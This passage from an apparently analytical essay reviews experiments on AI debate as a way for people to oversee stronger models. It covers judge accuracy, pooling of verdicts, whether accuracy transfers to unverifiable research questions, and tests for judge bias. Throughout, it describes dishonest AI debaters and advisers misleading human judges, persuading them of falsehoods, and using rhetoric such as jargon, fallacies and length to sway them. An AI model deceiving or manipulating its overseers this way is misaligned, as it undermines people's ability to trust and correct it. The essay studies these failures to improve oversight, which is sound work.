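Distrusting long arguments doesn't help much, because honest arguments can be long too. One honest argument about a physics puzzle had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. For some claims, the honest debater was almost certain and the dishonest debater gave a probability of 96 per cent, so the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to side with the honest debater. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps all being true, a judge who is 99 per cent sure of each step should be 74 per cent sure of the conclusion, but only 29 per cent sure if their confidence in each step drops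 to 96 per cent.

A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the liar's argument had this suspicious form. The reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to put into steps. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that an approach is going to get messy, without being able to prove it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably confident of many things without being able to write out a complete argument that a layperson could check.

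They believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. This is a strong claim from a small group who knew the questions very well, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They were less sure that such arguments mattered in ordinary free-flowing debates, where a liar has easier options.

### Debates about short stories

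In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University used multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY dataset, which anyone can answer by reading a text of roughly 5,000 words. Fourteen experienced writers each argued for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters, with up to three short quotations. They earned 10 cents when a judge accepted a right answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge accepted a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

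The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look through the whole story. When they also saw the quotations but not the arguments, they were right 72 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding the arguments lowered this to 68 to 72 per cent, and with the story alone it was 63 to 70 per cent. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, several of them after finding the arguments too misleading.

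The two arguments had not responded to each other, so the team added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They used the better half of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each verdict. With only the story and the quotations, the judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time, wrong 17.5 per cent, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. The difference could be due to chance. When the researchers set the incentives so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, wrong verdicts fell to between 13 and 14 per cent, whether or not the judges had seen arguments.

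In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and got a better result. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates between people, compared with 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. The evidence is weaker than the ten-point gap suggests, because the researchers began the debates in February but introduced consultancy only in June, and the mix of participants changed in between. Even if every session were independent, two equally accurate methods would produce a gap this large about 4 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage: judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies.

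A few months later, Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater, the 88 per cent against 78 mentioned earlier. Twenty-one judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They had practised for five weeks, and the researchers had selected them from a group of 30 because they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Michael credits the result to models having become good enough at debating. He may be right, but the judges and the rules had also changed.

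Khan and colleagues report 60 per cent accuracy for people judging alone, but they measured it on a separate batch of 24 questions. The 28-point gain over judging alone therefore comes from comparing results on different questions, which may not have been equally hard.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | What judges saw of the story | Comparison | Correct in comparison | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
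| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | Story and quotations | 72–74% | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for 5 minutes | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, people | Quotations only | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Quotations only | Consultancy | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |

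The most important difference between the trials is what debate was compared with. In both 2022 trials, the judges who saw no arguments still had both sides' quotations and could search the story themselves, so those trials measured what arguments add to evidence. In the later trials, a consultancy judge saw only the evidence that one adviser chose to reveal, and half the time that adviser was lying. Adding an opponent who supplies the missing quotation helps that judge a great deal, even if neither side's arguments are useful.

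A result from Khan and colleagues supports this explanation, though their judge was a model. The judge was much more accurate when debaters could present only quotations than when they could also argue, and it was less accurate when they could only argue. Free text seems to have helped the liar more than the honest debater, as it may have in 2022. Of the human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81 per cent said they relied mainly on the quotations. The trials may therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Debate is a good way to get relevant evidence to a judge who can't look for it, but it is much less clear that the arguing helps.

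The number of rounds probably matters less. Khan and colleagues' model judges did no better with six rounds than with one or two, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a model judge was as accurate after one turn as after two. The time limit doesn't explain much either, since varying it between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference in the pilot for the one-turn trial.

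The quality of the judges may explain much of the difference in results. The 194 online workers were doing quick piecework, while Michael and colleagues' judges were mostly competitive debaters who learned the right answer after every session. But no team changed the judges while keeping everything else the same, so we don't know how much the judges mattered.

### What went wrong when judges were wrong

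Michael et al. and Khan et al. both read the debates that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes, allowing more than one per verdict.

| Cause | Michael and colleagues, debates between people | Khan and colleagues, debates between models |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
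| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |

Both teams conclude that better honest debaters would make judges more accurate. That is likely, but the table can't establish it. The readers knew the right answer and had the story in front of them, so they could easily see which quotation was missing, but they couldn't know whether it would have persuaded the judge. More skilled debaters would also be better at lying. And because the teams examined only wrong verdicts, they would have missed any judge who reached the right verdict for a bad reason.

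For a safety case, false intuitions are a worse cause of wrong verdicts than overlooked sentences, because they can produce systematic errors rather than mostly random ones. False intuitions contributed to 29 per cent of the wrong verdicts in debates between people, but that is only about seven debates. Stopping early is easy to prevent with a rule, as Khan and colleagues did by fixing the number of rounds at three.

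Khan and colleagues collected between four and eight verdicts on each question in each condition, so they could test whether pooling helps. Weighting the verdicts by confidence raised accuracy in debates from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98. Pooling therefore corrected most of the errors, which makes them more like Rosa's than Sam's. An accuracy of 98 per cent still means one wrong answer in 47 questions, which is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10 per cent. It is also the best result from several pooling methods. The researchers don't know how much of the gain came from cancelling judges' mistakes and how much from cancelling poor performances by the honest debater.

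Judges' confidence was a useful but imperfect guide to whether their verdicts were right. In Khan and colleagues' debates without questions, judges reported at least 75 per cent confidence in 65 per cent of verdicts, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who reported at least 95 per cent confidence were right only 88 per cent of the time.

Letting the judge ask questions made no difference to accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates. This is surprising because a silent judge's misunderstanding decided the outcome of OpenAI's debate about P and BPP. Perhaps a question about a story leaves less room for misunderstanding than one about complexity theory.

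### Fact-checking and science with newer models

Trials since 2025 have used claims about the real world instead of invented stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o, given sources to cite, argued both sides for three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. The researchers selected 68 judges for their existing beliefs about the pandemic, and these judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy.

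The 2026 trial by Carro and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known topics in science and technology. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements to provide the correct answers. After a debate, 57.6 per cent of the judges were right, compared with 48.8 per cent after a consultancy. This is weak evidence that debate works better than consultancy. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and two groups of that size would differ by nine points or more about a quarter of the time even if the methods were equally good.

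Carro and colleagues also tested some of the remedies that UK AISI has suggested for unreliable raters. Majority voting raised groups' accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion did not help. People who had read a debate were right 63.0 per cent of the time before they talked it over and 62.2 per cent afterwards. Pooling verdicts had also improved accuracy for Khan and colleagues, but here it still left more than a third of the verdicts wrong.

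These trials support the earlier finding that people do better with two opponents than with one adviser, but the accuracy is far below 84 or 88 per cent. Carro and colleagues' judges started from below chance and read only one debate each, without weeks of practice, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote to them. These differences may help explain the lower accuracy, so it can't simply be attributed to newer models being better liars.

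### How strong the evidence about judges is

The best-supported result is that people judge more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, in which they hear one adviser who lies half the time. Michael and colleagues found this with human debaters, and Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues found it with models. Consultancy is a low standard, as already discussed. The two trials by Parrish and colleagues gave the comparison group the evidence from both sides, and judges who saw a debate did no better than that group. Someone could repeat that comparison fairly cheaply with today's debaters and a story hidden from the judges, which would be more informative than showing again that debate beats consultancy.

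The highest scores come from questions that a few sentences of text can settle. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a liar could invent a story in which the false answer was true, and the judge could not check it. Among such questions, difficulty may have little effect on how much debate helps. The model judge in the self-play experiment scored nine points higher with debate than with consultancy on both the easy and the hard questions, though it reached only 65.7 per cent on the hard ones.

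Khan and colleagues also tested human judges with weaker debaters. The judges were right less often than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where their accuracy was 86 to 92 per cent. At these levels of skill, stronger debaters on both sides seem to have helped judges reach correct verdicts. Human judges were almost equally accurate with two of the weaker debaters, even though model judges had rated those two very differently. A model judge's ratings are therefore a poor guide to how well a dishonest debater can mislead human judges.

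Current models can mislead many judges when they argue without an opponent. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, about half of the 140 judges who started with the right answer ended up wrong after an adviser argued for a false one. Advisers arguing for the truth did better and won over three-quarters of the 83 judges who started out wrong. In debates, 12 to 20 per cent of the judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer, depending on how confident they had been.

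*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied models arguing one to one with people. People who were unsure were as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. Falsehoods were less successful only when people were already confident of the right answer. Arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders, and the researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive. Almost all the judges of the hidden-story debates started out unsure. If their own judgement protects them so little against a skilled liar, they must rely mostly on the honest debater to expose the lie.

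## Whether accuracy carries over to questions nobody can check

Suppose someone runs the missing trial in mathematics and the judges are almost always right. Buhl and colleagues would like to use that result as evidence about research questions, where nobody can check the verdicts. They don't spell out the inference, but it seems to need three premises:

1. Judges are accurate on verifiable questions, even against skilled liars.
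2. Non-verifiable questions resemble verifiable ones in whatever makes judging succeed.
3. Debaters are no better at misleading judges about non-verifiable questions.

If judges are accurate on verifiable questions, and non-verifiable questions are similar enough, then judges should be accurate on non-verifiable questions too. The mathematics trial supports only the first premise, and a bigger trial would only support it more strongly. There is some reason to doubt the second, because trials include only questions that someone found a way to settle, and questions that are easy to settle may also be easy to judge.

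### A proof and a research question

One task in the sketch is to decide how a program that lets an AI model operate a computer should cache the model's context, which is the record of what the model has seen and done so far. Caching stores the model's processing of that record so that the model doesn't have to repeat it. Suppose Alice wants to keep every screen the model has seen, and Bob wants to keep only the last ten.

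A judge can check part of this debate as easily as a count of primes, by redoing the arithmetic. Say that a job takes 50 steps, that each step adds a screen of 2,000 tokens (word fragments), and that cached text costs a tenth as much to read as new text. The cache works only while everything before the new text stays the same. Alice's design keeps every screen, but Bob's keeps only the latest ten and has to process all ten as new text each time it drops the oldest. Alice's design reads 2.55 million tokens in total and Bob's reads 0.91 million, yet Alice's is cheaper. It costs as much as 345,000 new tokens, and Bob's costs as much as 829,000.

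The rest of the question is less like mathematics.

| | A mathematical proof | The caching question |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Each step is valid or invalid by itself | The judge can check the cost, but not whether 50 screens will confuse the model |
| Definitions | Everyone uses the same ones | The "appropriate" design may be the cheapest, the fastest or the most reliable |
| Evidence | One valid proof settles the matter | Tests on different jobs may point in different directions |
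| Know-how | Helps people find a proof, but they can check it without any | May be the best evidence there is |

Buhl and colleagues worry in particular about know-how. They suggest that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb that people pick up from many examples, and they think research taste and research plans may be hard to defend deductively. An engineer who has built twenty such programs may rightly expect Alice's design to fail on long jobs, but have no reason to give beyond that experience. Turning the experience into steps a judge could check might require an enormous argument, which training might never produce. Buhl and colleagues leave open how many questions in AI research are like this.

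If a true answer has no good deductive argument, debate is only less useful. A false answer that seems to have one is more dangerous, and the shifting definitions described earlier can make a false answer look well argued. For example, Bob might call his design "more reliable" in two sub-claims, meaning that it crashes less often in one and that it finishes more jobs in the other.

The best argument that accuracy carries over is that a judge may not have to answer the whole question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that debate could break a fuzzy judgement into smaller objections that a judge can evaluate, such as a hidden flaw in an experiment. Suppose Bob compared two designs only on jobs of ten steps or fewer. Alice can point out that the designs do the same thing on such jobs, and any judge can see that the test is worthless. This seems right, but the judge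 must still weigh whatever evidence survives the objections. The paper offers the idea as a hypothesis, since its experiments covered only programming and logic puzzles.

### Room to mislead

Evidence about research is easier to slant than a proof, whose steps are valid or invalid however a debater describes them. If a design raises the share of finished jobs from 90 to 95 per cent, one debater can truthfully say that it halves the failures and the other that it adds only five percentage points. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that rules that keep every statement accurate don't control how a person interprets the evidence. A debate could reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a misleading impression that affects later verdicts.

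Experts can be influenced this way too. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked specialists in natural language processing (NLP) which of two research ideas would do better in experiments. They often chose the worse idea when it was the more mathematically complex one. A debater could exploit this by making a weak proposal look more mathematical.

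Kenton and colleagues now think "hacking the judge is the default outcome from training with debate" unless the rules restrict the debaters. They also warn that tasks with ambiguous correctness may behave differently from their mathematics problems. A developer who applied their restrictions to research questions would have no known answers against which to check whether the restrictions still worked. The mathematics trial would not have revealed a trick that works only on research questions.

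### Knowing more and thinking better

In the trials with the best results, debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Researchers used this difference in information as a stand-in for the greater ability of future AI systems. But a debater can supply a missing fact by quoting the story, while a judge who reasons less well than the debaters may have every fact and still not see what follows.

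*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by an earlier Google DeepMind team that Kenton also led, tested both kinds of gap. The team took 128 questions from each of nine collections and gave each question two possible answers. Three collections came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five gave the debaters no extra information and covered mathematics, code, logic, science and general knowledge. One used images that both the debaters and the judges could see. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and all the judges were models.

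Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. The comparison with a judge who answered alone was much less favourable.

| Model judge | Debate compared with judging alone, article hidden | Debate compared with judging alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
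| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The two judges in the middle rows matter most because they were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. Debate helped these judges only slightly or not at all when nothing was hidden from them. Where an article was hidden, every judge did better with the article itself than with a debate about it. Stronger debaters clearly improved judges' accuracy when there was a hidden article but improved it much less otherwise, which is a problem for the hope that debate will keep pace with more capable systems.

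These models are now obsolete, and the team suspected that their training had prepared them to answer questions rather than judge debates. But newer models have also given mixed results when nothing is hidden from the judge, in the programming and logic experiments described earlier and in the trial by Carro and colleagues. In that trial, most model judges gained less from debate than people did.

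Human trials have hardly tested the reasoning gap. Carro and colleagues used no hidden text, but their questions were about little-known technologies, so the judges probably lacked knowledge more than reasoning ability. OpenAI's physics puzzles came closer to testing it because they contained all the information the judge needed, but those debates never worked reliably.

### A threshold that may move

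Irving and Askell suggest in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate improves a strong judge who is willing to drop a bias once someone points it out, but worsens a weak judge who welcomes arguments for the bias. If so, debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it. They call this only an intuition, and add that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

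The earlier reward calculation also has a threshold, at half the verdicts being correct, and it applies separately to each kind of question. A judge could therefore be right well over half the time on mathematics but less than half the time on caching.

Experiments with model judges give the idea some support. The weakest judge tested in 2024 did worse with debate when nothing was hidden, while a somewhat stronger one did better. Gemini 1.0 Pro clearly gained from debate on one kind of question but not on another, so the threshold, if there is one, seems to vary with the kind of question.

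Whether accuracy carries over also can't depend on a judge's accuracy alone. Two of the model judges that Carro and colleagues tested were right about 85 per cent of the time before reading a debate. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 was right 90.4 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 78.9 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance. Whether a judge checks a critic's claims matters too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one of the unsuccessful judges had checked the solution for itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent of those with one. If people defer in a similar way, they may do so most on the questions that are hardest to check.

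### Whether good judges stay good in another field

Irving and Askell say they would have little confidence in judges whose ability in one field didn't carry over to others. They note that expertise often doesn't transfer, but think skill at evaluating arguments might.

Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges," modeled on the superforecasters in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. These amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and did so for years. Their skill came from methods and habits of thought that improved with practice. Even brief training in probability helped ordinary forecasters for a year or more.

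The comparison with forecasters is encouraging, because the same people kept doing well on questions about varied world events. But unlike judges of questions nobody can check, forecasters eventually learn how each question turned out, and they don't usually have an opponent who chooses what they read in order to mislead them.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that knowledge from experiments in one research setting helps AI models predict results in another. This doesn't show that people's skill at judging arguments also carries over. None of the human trials described so far had the same people judge debates in two fields. Carro and colleagues did ask some people about a related claim after a debate, but the improvement on that claim was small enough to be chance.

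Directly testing whether skill at judging debates transfers from one field to another would require each person to judge many debates. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 80 per cent and typically varies by 5 points from person to person. If each person judges 20 debates in each field, luck alone will typically move a score by 9 points. The correlation between people's scores in the two fields would then be only about 0.24, even if skill transferred perfectly. With 200 debates in each field, it would be about 0.76.

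Even a high correlation would not be enough for a safety case, which depends on how accurate the judges are as well as which of them are best. The correlation would show that the best judges in mathematics are also the best judges of research questions, but everyone's accuracy might be 30 percentage points lower on the research questions.

### Comparing formats, or narrowing the domain

Researchers could compare formats without trying to estimate their absolute accuracy, since rankings may carry over to questions nobody can check even if percentages don't. The 2024 results support this for debate and consultancy, since judges were more accurate with debate on every kind of task. Rahman and colleagues found the same ranking among people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19. But whether debate did better than a judge working alone depended on the task. A safety case also needs an error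 rate, which can't be worked out from a ranking. A format that cuts wrong verdicts from 40 to 30 per cent ranks higher but is still far from the 1 per cent in the earlier example.

Developers could also narrow the domain until it resembles the trial. Buhl and colleagues partly do this by excluding value judgements. A stricter developer might let the agent work out the cost of a cache but not choose the design. This makes the inference safer, but the agent loses most of its usefulness because choosing well is a large part of research.

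The boundary would also have to exclude almost every question outside the trial's range. In the earlier example, a run of 1,000 actions caused harm if 30 of them were wrong. If 3 per cent of the actions depended on questions outside that range, and judges were systematically wrong about those questions, a run could reach 30 errors even if judges were right about everything else.

### Questions whose answers arrive later

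The most promising reply is to use questions that nobody can check when the judge decides but that can be checked later. For example, a trial could ask people to judge a debate about the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. To test whether accuracy carries over, researchers could predict the judges' accuracy from a mathematics trial, then compare that prediction with how accurate the judges turned out to be.

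Several recent studies contain suitable questions, though none had people judge debates about them. Wen and colleagues collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, and 25 NLP specialists predicted the winners of 45 pairs. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked experts and models about the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) concerns A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and predict each change's effect before running it.

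| Study | How often people were right | How well AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 48.9% (majority of five specialists) | 64.4%, after training on past results |
| Sehwag and colleagues | About 20% | 14–26% |
| *The Judge Knows When It Knows* | 48.5% | Better than chance on the half it chose to answer |
| Bansal and colleagues | Not tested | Best model predicted the direction of change 82% of the time |

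Low human scores are an advantage here because they mean that the false answer is plausible and the judge doesn't already know the true one, as Irving and Askell require. The AI scores suggest that debaters would sometimes have something useful to tell the judge, but the scores vary a lot between tasks. The best model in Bansal and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 94 per cent of the variation in results on one task and 39 per cent on another.

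The specialists' mistakes may be partly systematic. Individual specialists agreed with the majority of their group of five 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 69 per cent if they had all tossed coins. With 45 pairs, that difference is too large to put down to chance. The specialists seem to have shared some opinions about what makes an idea good that had little to do with which ideas worked. Still, they got only 45 pairs to judge, and 22 right answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 34 to 63 per cent. Taking the best specialist on each topic raised the score to 60 per cent, but the researchers chose those specialists by their scores on the same questions.

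In the A/B study, a majority vote of 15 practitioners was right on 24 of 50 tests. The paper attributes this to an error they all share, but they may also have been guessing, in which case voting wouldn't help either. Their confidence didn't indicate accuracy, since the answers they felt sure of were right 49.3 per cent of the time.

Sehwag and colleagues found the opposite among scientists, whose accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the results they considered least predictable to about 80 per cent on those they considered most predictable. Letting judges abstain might therefore work well for laboratory science and fail for product design, and a trial in only one field wouldn't reveal the difference.

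### What a later answer leaves out

An experiment can give the wrong answer. Suppose Alice's caching design would finish 62 per cent of all jobs and Bob's 60 per cent. If researchers try each design on 500 jobs, the worse one will finish more jobs about a quarter of the time. A perfect judge would appear to be wrong in about a quarter of such debates. Reducing that to 1 per cent would take about 6,400 jobs per design.

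*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of noise by repeating 24 machine-learning experiments nine times each. Jaffe and Sherburn scored predictions by their error relative to the usual change from one experiment to the next. Guessing the best score so far gave an error of 0.561, but even a perfect predictor's error would have been at least 0.211. Researchers who use such questions in a trial therefore have to repeat the experiments or choose pairs with large differences.

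The result may also depend on how the question is worded. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents propose experiments and say in advance what result would count as success. Four of the experiments tested the same hypothesis, and reviewers thought all four supported it. Three required a difference of at least 5 percentage points and succeeded, while the fourth required 8 and failed. A judge who correctly believed the hypothesis could have been marked right or wrong depending on the threshold.

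Questions whose answers become known later are also more clearly defined than most research questions, because someone has already decided what to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from AI models that were designing experiments on four tasks, and the models became roughly half as efficient. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the study looked at designing experiments, not judging debates. But it suggests that success on well-defined questions may overstate success on vague ones.

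Some of the most important questions will not be answered in time to help. One, described earlier, is what a safety test on a small model shows about a much more powerful one. Developers could instead ask judges whether a test that catches deception in one small model will also catch it in another that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. Researchers could check those verdicts within weeks, but applying the results to the powerful system would require another inference from questions they can check to one they can't.

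## Checking verdicts for known biases

Researchers can't score a verdict on the caching question when the judge gives it, but they can still prove that some verdicts are wrong, because contradictory verdicts can't all be right. If Bob rewrites his argument in more technical language without changing its content, and a tenth of the judges switch to his side, those judges were wrong either before or after the switch, whichever design is better. Buhl and colleagues propose checking judges for known biases but don't say how, and tests like this are the obvious place to start.

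### Three tests that need no answer

The most direct test changes something that has no bearing on the right answer, such as who speaks first, how long a speech is or how much jargon it contains, and checks whether the verdict changes. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers this way. They answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly gave each a White-sounding or an African American-sounding name, and found that the name changed how often employers replied.

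In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose turning a résumé experiment on racial discrimination by employers into a debate about whether to call an applicant back. Nobody knows the right answer for a particular résumé, but most people would agree that it shouldn't depend on the name. An argument based on the name might strike judges as racist and deter at least some of them from discriminating. However, the judges would know they were in an experiment, which the employers didn't, so they might be more careful than usual.

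Researchers can also ask for several judgements and check them against the rules of logic or probability. Irving and Askell suggest debates about gambles, because psychologists have studied in detail how people misjudge them. Erev and colleagues defined a family of gambles that reproduces 14 known biases and can supply endless new questions. Someone who prefers a guaranteed $2 to the gamble described earlier (a 40 per cent chance of $1, and otherwise $3) may simply dislike risk. But the experimenter could instead give them $3 and offer a choice between returning $1 for certain and a 40 per cent chance of returning $2. These are the same two options, so anyone who chooses the certain option in one version and gambles in the other is being inconsistent, and one side in a debate could point this out.

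The same approach works for claims about research. Charlie Steiner imagines judges who find negative-sounding claims improbable. Asking half of them whether Bob's cache will cope with long jobs, and the other half whether it won't, would reveal this bias. Suppose 45 per cent of the first group agree that it will, and 35 per cent of the second group agree that it won't. The other 65 per cent of the second group are in effect siding with Bob, so his support is 20 points higher when the claim is worded negatively.

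Another test is to record what judges believe before the debate and check whether their verdicts follow those beliefs. The results are harder to interpret, because what a judge already knows is often relevant to the question.

### What a shift in verdicts proves

Suppose researchers randomly assign judges to two versions of a debate with the same correct answer. A fraction a of the first group picks Alice's answer, and a smaller fraction b of the second group does. The gap is d = a − b.

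- If Alice is right, the two groups' error rates are 1 − a and 1 − b. Since b = a − d, these average (1 − a) + d/2.
- If Alice is wrong, the error rates are a and b. Since a = b + d, these average b + d/2.

Neither 1 − a nor b can be negative, so the average error is at least d/2 in both cases. A gap of 20 points proves that at least 10 per cent of the verdicts are wrong, provided there are enough judges to rule out chance.

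The true error can be much higher, as it is in most of these invented cases.

| Choose Alice, version 1 | Choose Alice, version 2 | Minimum error (d/2) | Average error if Alice is right | Average error if Alice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The middle row is the most worrying for a developer. In the other two rows, a large panel would reach the same majority verdict on both versions, so voting would cancel the effect of the change. In the middle row, the majority verdict changes between versions, so it must be wrong about one of them. This is a systematic error as defined earlier, and researchers can find it without knowing which side is right.

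If the judges of a single debate split 60 to 40, at least 40 per cent of them are wrong, but the split doesn't show why. To identify a cause, researchers can change one feature of the debate, such as the amount of jargon, and check whether the verdicts change. The cause matters because random mistakes average out over training, while a preference for jargon won't, since debaters can learn to use jargon.

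If verdicts stay the same when the speaking order or speech length changes, that proves very little about whether they are correct, because judges who are all wrong about both versions of a debate also show no difference. For example, the eminent physicists of 1880 might well have wrongly backed the aether regardless of who spoke first or how long the speeches were.

### Detective stories with added rhetoric

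Liu and colleagues (October 2026) ran a test of this kind with 369 people and 68 debates. For each of four detective stories, they generated a plain debate in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides set out facts, argued and replied to each other. They then rewrote one side's argument and reply in 16 ways and left the other side's words unchanged. Each participant judged one debate without having read the story, and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the culprit.

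| Manipulation | What the rewritten side did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built its case around the facts in its own opening speech | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on a bad form of argument, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or professional-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
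| Length | Used many more words and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The shift of 8.6 points is already half the gap between opposite versions. When the side that spoke first used the rhetoric, 66.9 per cent of judges chose that side, compared with 49.7 per cent when its opponent used it. The gap d is therefore 17.2 points, so at least 8.6 per cent of the verdicts must have been wrong. The first speaker was right in two stories and wrong in the other two, but the bound holds for each story and so for their average. Allowing for chance, the minimum could be from about 3 to 14 per cent.

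Because the stories have known culprits, we can compare this minimum with the actual error. Judges were wrong about 48 per cent of the time, so the test detected less than a fifth of the error. Someone who didn't know the culprits could have detected more from the judges' disagreements. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, 72, 66, 51 and 29 per cent picked the culprit in the four stories respectively. Counting the judges in the minority on each story would have shown that at least 35 per cent of those verdicts were wrong, compared with a true figure of 47 per cent.

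The rhetoric had no visible effect on average accuracy because the researchers had given it to the correct side as often as to the incorrect one. Judges were right 51.5 per cent of the time in debates with rhetoric and 51.4 per cent in debates without it. Measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the bias.

None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect by itself, but this is poor evidence that any of them is harmless. Only 72 to 76 people judged debates with each manipulation, and all four confidence intervals are consistent with a true shift of 15 points. A safety case would need much narrower intervals. Even if jargon has no effect, a trial of this design would need about 9,000 judges for jargon alone to show that it shifts verdicts by less than one point.

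### How far to trust the 8.6 points

Liu and colleagues screened the debates before showing them to anyone. Six model judges read each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side the rhetoric favoured and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. One version full of jargon reduced the number of models that picked the culprit from five to none. The result therefore applies to rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and ordinary jargon may have less effect. This is a sensible thing to measure for a safety case, since training also reinforces rhetoric that works. However, training would select for it much more strongly, and would favour rhetoric that works on the judge who gives the verdicts.

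Of the manipulations, length came closest to statistical significance, but it is also the hardest to call irrelevant. The longer version contained an extra reason, which a sensible judge may give weight to. The bound on error still holds, because the culprit is the same in both versions, but some of the shift may reflect ordinary persuasion rather than a preference for long speeches.

In the plain debates, 70.8 per cent of judges chose the side that spoke first. Rhetoric from that side didn't raise the figure, but rhetoric from the other side lowered it by 21 percentage points. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this pattern may be partly chance. Rhetorical tricks may also work mainly for the debater who speaks last.

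The researchers also report a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But each story ran in only one order, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories in which the accuser spoke second may have been harder. Researchers would have to show every debate in both orders to settle this, as Carro and colleagues did. The small number of stories also limits the main result. The interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points accounts for chance differences in who took part, but not for the choice of stories.

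Watching out for bias did little to protect the judges. After giving their verdicts, they reported noticing bias in 55 per cent of the manipulated debates and 49 per cent of the plain ones. Only 30 per cent correctly said which side had used the rhetoric. Those judges had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Spotting the rhetoric may not explain this difference, since some of them may have called a side biased because they had just rejected it. They were also no better than the others at finding the culprit. People who were familiar with the particular bias followed it as often as those who were not.

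### When the judge already has an opinion

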